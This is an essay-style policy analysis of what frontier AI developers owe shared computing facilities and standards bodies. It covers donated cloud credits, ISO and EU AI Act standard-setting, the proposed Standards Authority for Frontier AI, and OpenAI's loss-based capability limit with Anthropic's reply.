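Companies have mostly contributed to these facilities in kind. According to NSF, Nvidia's $30 million contribution to the NAIRR pilot includes $24 million of computing on its own cloud, and Microsoft's $20 million contribution is in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social impacts, and up to $250,000 more for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to Claude.

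| Contribution | Who chooses the projects | Does it tie users to a supplier? | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | the facility | no | not once it has paid |
| Donated hardware | the facility | partly, since software may need rewriting for another maker's chips | not once it has delivered, though it can stop providing repairs and updates |
| Cloud credits | the facility, unless the company sets conditions | yes, since users build their projects on the company's cloud | it can let them expire and decline to renew them |
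| Model access | often the company, by limiting the topics or the number of users | yes, since the results depend on its model | yes, and it can also retire the model |

The announced value of donated computing time can overstate what the donor gives up. Suppose a cloud company gives away a million chip-hours that it normally sells for $2.50 each. It can announce a gift of $2.5 million, but if the chips would otherwise have been idle and cost 40 cents an hour to run, it has given up only $400,000. The researchers still get the full benefit, so this is a good use of idle machines. But the company shouldn't count the full $2.5 million towards its share of a cost that others are paying in cash. A policy brief on the website of the think tank WATHI recommends that the G20 set a standard way to value such contributions.

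Hardware makers often have a commercial reason to be generous. *AI Research Resource* (2025), a government page, lists the British scheme's corporate partners as AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia, none of them a frontier developer. AMD and Dell have announced a laboratory at Cambridge for AI infrastructure built with AMD technology, the IET reports. People who learn to program AMD's chips there may buy them later. This is acceptable if the facility stays free to buy from others. The British scheme uses chips from three makers, although users may have to adapt their software when they move between machines.

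Governments can accept contributions to a shared computing facility without giving the contributors control over it. DSIT will decide who gets time on the new British machine, whichever organisation hosts it. California law requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", so donated credits on another provider's cloud couldn't replace it.

Researchers, like evaluators, can get access to a closed model only from its developer. OpenAI's restriction to safety and social impacts gives researchers less freedom than cash would, but it fits what a developer owes better than Anthropic's offer did. Helping climate scientists is kind, but it does nothing to check the risks that Claude creates. (Both offers date from the pilot phase, and neither was large.)

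Ordinary access lets a researcher send questions to a model and read the answers, which is enough to test for bias but not to study how the model works inside. If the company later retires the model, nobody can repeat the study. A developer that takes its duty seriously could keep old versions available to researchers for a fixed number of years, let an outside panel choose the research projects, and promise not to cancel anyone's access over an unwelcome result. It could also run experiments on the internals of closed models for researchers without handing over the weights.

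### Countries with little computing power

The British, American and European schemes mostly serve their own residents, so a researcher in Kenya generally can't apply to them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped where the big cloud companies keep their AI chips and found that some countries host chips suited to training models, others have chips more suited to running them, and many have none.

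The argument from risk also applies abroad. A developer that offers a chatbot in Kenya exposes people there to the chatbot's faults, and the safeguards may work less well in Swahili than in the languages the developer tested most. Kenyan researchers are well placed to find out. They need only access to the model and a modest amount of computing time, which would cost a frontier developer very little. The developer owes them this support for much the same reason that it owes evaluators at home access to its models.

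Some people think poorer countries are entitled to much more. In an account of a university event on sharing computing power, Duke Deep Tech argues that countries in the Global South need the means to build and oversee AI as well as a place in the discussion. One reason to take this seriously, given by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, is that governments may find it easier to regulate AI when the chips are on their own territory. But the duty to share computing power fairly between countries falls on governments first. A developer can help, as it can with other just institutions, but it has some choice about how, and it can't be obliged to provide a data centre for every country.

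A large gift could also leave a country less able to oversee AI. If a health ministry builds its services on one company's free credits, the government will hesitate to fine that company because the company could end the credits. Donated chips avoid this problem, but they will sit unused without reliable electricity and trained staff.

Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* covers a panel that discussed an alliance for computing power and looked for lessons in Gavi, which pools money from governments and other donors to help poorer countries get vaccines. A similar fund could buy computing time from several suppliers and give the countries that use it a say in how it is shared, so no donor could punish a government by cutting off its access. Unlike a vaccine, which can protect a child for years, computing time is gone as soon as somebody uses it. Developers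 that joined would therefore have to promise contributions over many years, or researchers would lose their access halfway through a project.

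## What developers owe standards bodies

A standards body needs a developer's engineers, because few other people know how frontier models behave, whereas a supercomputer centre needs chips or cash and can mostly do without the developer's advice. But the engineers then help write the rules that customers and regulators will use to judge their employer.

### From proposal to legal effect

ISO and IEC take most standards through the same stages, often over about three years. Suppose somebody wants a standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents.

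| Stage | What happens | Why developers' knowledge helps | How it can become control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | national standards bodies vote on whether to start, and some promise experts | developers know which incidents are common | they can define the topic so that it leaves out their own worst problem |
| Working group | experts write a draft | they know what a company's logs can record | whoever can spare the most staff writes most of the text |
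| Comment | national bodies object, and the group answers each objection | developers can spot requirements that nobody could meet | they can bury a clause in objections |
| Vote | national bodies approve or reject the draft | hardly at all | a company with staff in many countries can influence many votes |
| Adoption | companies and their customers start using the standard | developers find out what works in practice | if the largest companies ignore the standard, it fails |
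| Legal effect | a law or contract refers to the standard | officials need help with technical terms | vague wording lets a company comply without changing anything |

At ISO, each country has one vote and companies have none. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 countries vote and 8 oppose the draft, it fails even though 73 per cent are in favour. A multinational's staff can sit on several of the national committees that decide how to vote, and in this example the company would need to win over only eight of them to block the draft.

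Before the vote, ISO also tries to reach consensus, which roughly means that no important group still has a serious objection. This protects minorities, but it lets a company delay a draft for months just by continuing to object.

Industry groups can move faster because they skip most of these stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The framework scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Member companies helped write the first version. Outsiders can comment until December 21, 2026, and the Forum will then consult its members on what to change.

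The companies' help was necessary because they see attacks on their models that nobody else sees. But if a high rating comes to mean that a company must fix the flaw at once, low ratings will save every member money. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. The second check is more important, because assessors could all agree and all be too lenient.

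Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Under the EU's AI Act, once the European Commission has listed a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, officials presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A single word in such a standard can therefore be worth a lot of money. If the draft requires "appropriate" testing instead of a stated number of tests, a company can comply with far less work.

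### Who can afford a seat

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at who sat on the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. More than half of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than a tenth came from civil society.

The count is a bad sign for people who neither buy nor sell AI, such as job applicants, because hardly anyone on the committee has a reason to think about them first. It doesn't show that companies got the wording they wanted, because a company that buys AI, such as a bank, and a developer that sells it may want opposite things.

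Committee work is expensive even when membership fees are low. Suppose an expert who costs her employer $200,000 a year spends one day a week on a standard for three years. That comes to $120,000, before travel. Microsoft can easily afford this, but a patients' group with three employees would lose a fifth of one employee's time. Small AI companies have the same problem. The EU pays a few organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses to take part in European standards work. They can comment on drafts, but the national bodies vote on them.

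### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to get the main standards published by the end of 2026. The measures let small groups of experts finish the delayed drafts, and let CEN and CENELEC publish a draft that had passed the main vote without holding a final vote.

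The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

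For job applicants this means at least 16 more months without the protection that the law promised them. Companies get more time, but they also have to plan without knowing exactly what officials will accept. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret the Act while it waits, and a startup often can't. The emergency measures could make this inequality worse, since a small group working quickly is hardest to follow for people who can spare only a day a month. (The delay affects frontier developers less directly, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with a code of practice to go with them.)

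None of this shows that developers caused the delay. Standards bodies usually write tests for things like the strength of a cable, but their work under the Act also covers risks to people's rights, which are much harder to write tests for. Still, any company that expects to gain from a postponement has a reason to work slowly. It could raise a known objection late, or send an expert with no authority to agree to anything, and so damage the institution while appearing to help it.

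### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most capable AI models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. AI companies would fund the new body, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

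Under the terms set out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models to a standards body up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Submission would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The paper describes such a body as reasonable if it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

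In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. According to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, officials drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

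OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

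SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The companies hadn't decided whether it should also run tests itself. Some working group members thought the American testing centre had too little money for the job, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

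The names under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. 李 notes that nobody had yet approached some of the candidates.

### How SAFA differs from FINRA

FINRA polices its own industry, but its authority comes from Congress, through a 1938 amendment to the main American law on securities trading.

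| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | federal statute | none, only an agreement among companies |
| Membership | most brokers that deal with the public must join | undecided |
| Approval of rules | the SEC approves most rule changes | no government role |
| Penalties | fines, suspension and expulsion, which the SEC can review | not announced |
| Board | more public members than industry ones | undecided |

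A developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public. SAFA would therefore have trouble enforcing any rule that a member strongly disliked. In 2024 a federal appeals court limited even FINRA's power, stopping it from expelling a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that letting a private body put a company out of business by itself was probably unconstitutional.

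SAFA would also decide which models are "frontier" models that need testing. 李 reports that the companies didn't expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round, although their models could come under the rules later. Some people in the industry worry that developers of open models would then face standards they didn't help write.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. As quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere competes with all three companies, and its safety framework scored lowest in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, so it might not welcome strict standards from anybody. But his complaint has some merit, because the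 three companies are deciding how to judge a market in which they are the leading sellers.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient.

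Hassabis defends industry funding because a testing body needs world-class staff and a great deal of computing power, and AI companies have the money for both. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The companies can also point out that they asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it.

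These replies justify starting without the government, but not excluding rivals and the public. Without a law, SAFA could reserve most of its board for people from outside the industry and let any affected developer comment on drafts. Even these steps might not be enough. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that public members outnumber industry members at FINRA, yet critics still worry that the public members' interests can change over time.

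They would therefore separate the writing of standards from the building of tests. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, but no money from an AI company should influence what counts as "safe". This is stricter than anything ISO does, since employers pay most of the experts who draft its standards. It would be hard to apply completely, because a standard written without any developer's engineers might be unworkable. But a standards body could use neutral funding to pay the chair and editors, who decide what goes into the next draft, and let company experts advise them.

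### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of how capable models are. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage is called pretraining. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the token that really came next, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

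and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The article reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.

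OpenAI made a real contribution by publishing the figures, because they show competitors where it stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic to publish its own, and to explain why if it thought the measure was poor. Anthropic did both four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shared its loss curve and described loss as an excellent research tool, but one with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

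Different companies' loss figures aren't comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code, and one company's code could be easier to predict than the other's. They may also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a page of code, and each has a total loss of 500. If one company's software cuts the page into 500 tokens and the other's into 400, the first model's loss is 1.0 per token and the second's is 1.25.

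Measuring per character instead of per token would correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. Testing every model on the same text would remove the differences caused by the text, but developers might train on that text if they had it. A neutral standards body could keep the text secret and run the measurement itself, which no developer can credibly do for its rivals.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan warns that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

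Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52 per cent as fast*. Among open models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models (the margin of error runs from 35 to 75 per cent). A limit on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure fully applies to closed models, and it could be too low even for open ones, because developers would put more effort into other methods once pretraining was limited.

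The exchange is a good example of how developers should treat a proposed standard. OpenAI gave up some secrecy to make its proposal, and Anthropic backed its objections with its own data. But each company still scores itself. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators in the labs, but OpenAI's two essays on the subject propose no outside check, according to The Rupture Brief.

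### Giving protocols to a foundation

Developers need less persuading to share a protocol, a set of rules that lets different programs work together. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to connect to outside tools such as calendars and databases. Anthropic's rivals soon adopted it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. Google had given the Linux Foundation its own protocol for communication between agents, Agent2Agent, that June.

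These gifts also helped the developers who made them. A protocol becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, and a rival will hesitate to build on one whose owner could change the terms later. Anthropic gave up little that it could have sold, and gained more tools that work with Claude. So the gifts are weak evidence of whether developers will support a standard that goes against their interests, such as a strict test their own model might fail.

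Moving a protocol to a foundation is still a good way to meet part of the duty, because a startup can then use the protocol without fearing that a competitor will shut it out. But the move doesn't remove the original developer's influence. The Model Context Protocol's existing maintainers kept directing its technical development, and companies that pay the foundation's highest fees get seats on its board. The developer should also let outsiders who have done enough of the work become maintainers.

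### Five things developers owe

A developer whose models create serious risks owes standards bodies some of its experts' time, for the same reason it owes evaluators access: people are entitled to rules that work, and a few companies have most of the knowledge needed to write them. The invoice company described earlier might only owe a committee an answer when it asks how the product works. A frontier developer should send people who know the subject, let them say things that don't suit the company, and accept that someone else will draft the rules.

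A developer also owes the committee its relevant results, including bad ones. Suppose the committee wants to require a certain safeguard, and the developer's own tests show that attackers get past it one time in five. If the developer keeps quiet, every company that follows the standard will install a weak safeguard and think it is protected. The developer can leave out details that would help attackers, but it must still report the failure rate. It should also disclose any patents it holds on a method that the standard would require. Otherwise it could wait until everybody depended on the method and then charge them for it.

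Developers should help pay for participants who can't afford to take part. At a full-time rate of $200,000 a year, 20 experts working one day a week would cost $800,000 a year, or about $133,000 for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. The standards body should hold the money and choose the people, so that no developer can pick a friendly consumer group. This duty is partly one of fairness, because a standard that only large companies have shaped is likely to burden everyone else, and those companies shouldn't profit from the others' absence.

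A developer also must not block a standard for its own advantage. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubes that protect wiring in buildings, tried to keep plastic conduit out of the country's main electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, and some may have sincerely believed that plastic was unsafe. But the people they recruited had joined only to vote and added no knowledge about conduit, and without them the proposal would have passed easily.

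An AI developer could do something similar by filling national committees with its staff, and it would be wrong for the same reason. Opposing a draft because it wouldn't work is different, even if the developer also stands to gain. An objection is more likely to be of this second kind if the developer can give reasons that would persuade a company with nothing at stake, and will publish the evidence for them.

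The last duty is to follow the standard once the committee has adopted it. Many standards work only if nearly everyone uses them. If five developers report incidents in a common format and a sixth invents its own, the sixth's reports are hard to compare with the others. The duty is strongest for a developer that took part in a fair process, because it expected others to accept the result if they lost. The White House accord's signatories will soon have chances to show whether they accept results they dislike at their regular meetings on standards.

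### When the developer thinks the standard is bad

Suppose a committee adopts a standard for testing whether models can help with cyberattacks, and developer A voted against it.

A developer that thinks a standard wastes money, because it requires 300 hours of testing when 100 would find nearly everything, should still follow it. The developer can do the 300 hours, publish what the last 200 found, and use that as evidence when the committee next revises the standard. If every developer skipped the parts it thought wasteful, most would decide that the parts they disliked were wasteful, and customers couldn't rely on the result.

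If A thinks the standard is too weak, it should follow the standard and do more. Advertising a pass as proof of safety would be misleading if A privately believes that a dangerous model could pass too. A should publish its reasons for believing this, even though doing so makes its certificate less impressive.

The hardest case is when following a standard would do harm. Suppose a standard requires developers to publish the full details of every jailbreak within a week, and A has found one that works on all its rivals' models and will take a month to fix. Publishing would give attackers three weeks to use it. A should hold back the details and tell the standards body and the affected companies at once. It should also admit publicly that it hasn't complied, because it could be wrong, and others can correct it only if they know what it did. European law leaves room for this kind of disagreement,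 since a company that doesn't follow a listed standard can try to show that it meets the law in another way.

A developer can easily persuade itself that an inconvenient standard is harmful, so the timing of its objection is good evidence of whether the objection is sincere. An objection raised during the comment period, before the developer knew how its own model would perform, is probably sincere. If the developer discovered the problem only after failing the test, the committee should ask to see the evidence before accepting its claim.

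A company that had no chance to comment on a standard has no duty to follow it merely because others published it first. If SAFA issues a standard that its three founders wrote without Cohere, Cohere still owes the public precautions against the risks its own models create. If SAFA's test is the best one available, Cohere should use it or something equally good, and it can still argue that it deserved a say in writing the test.
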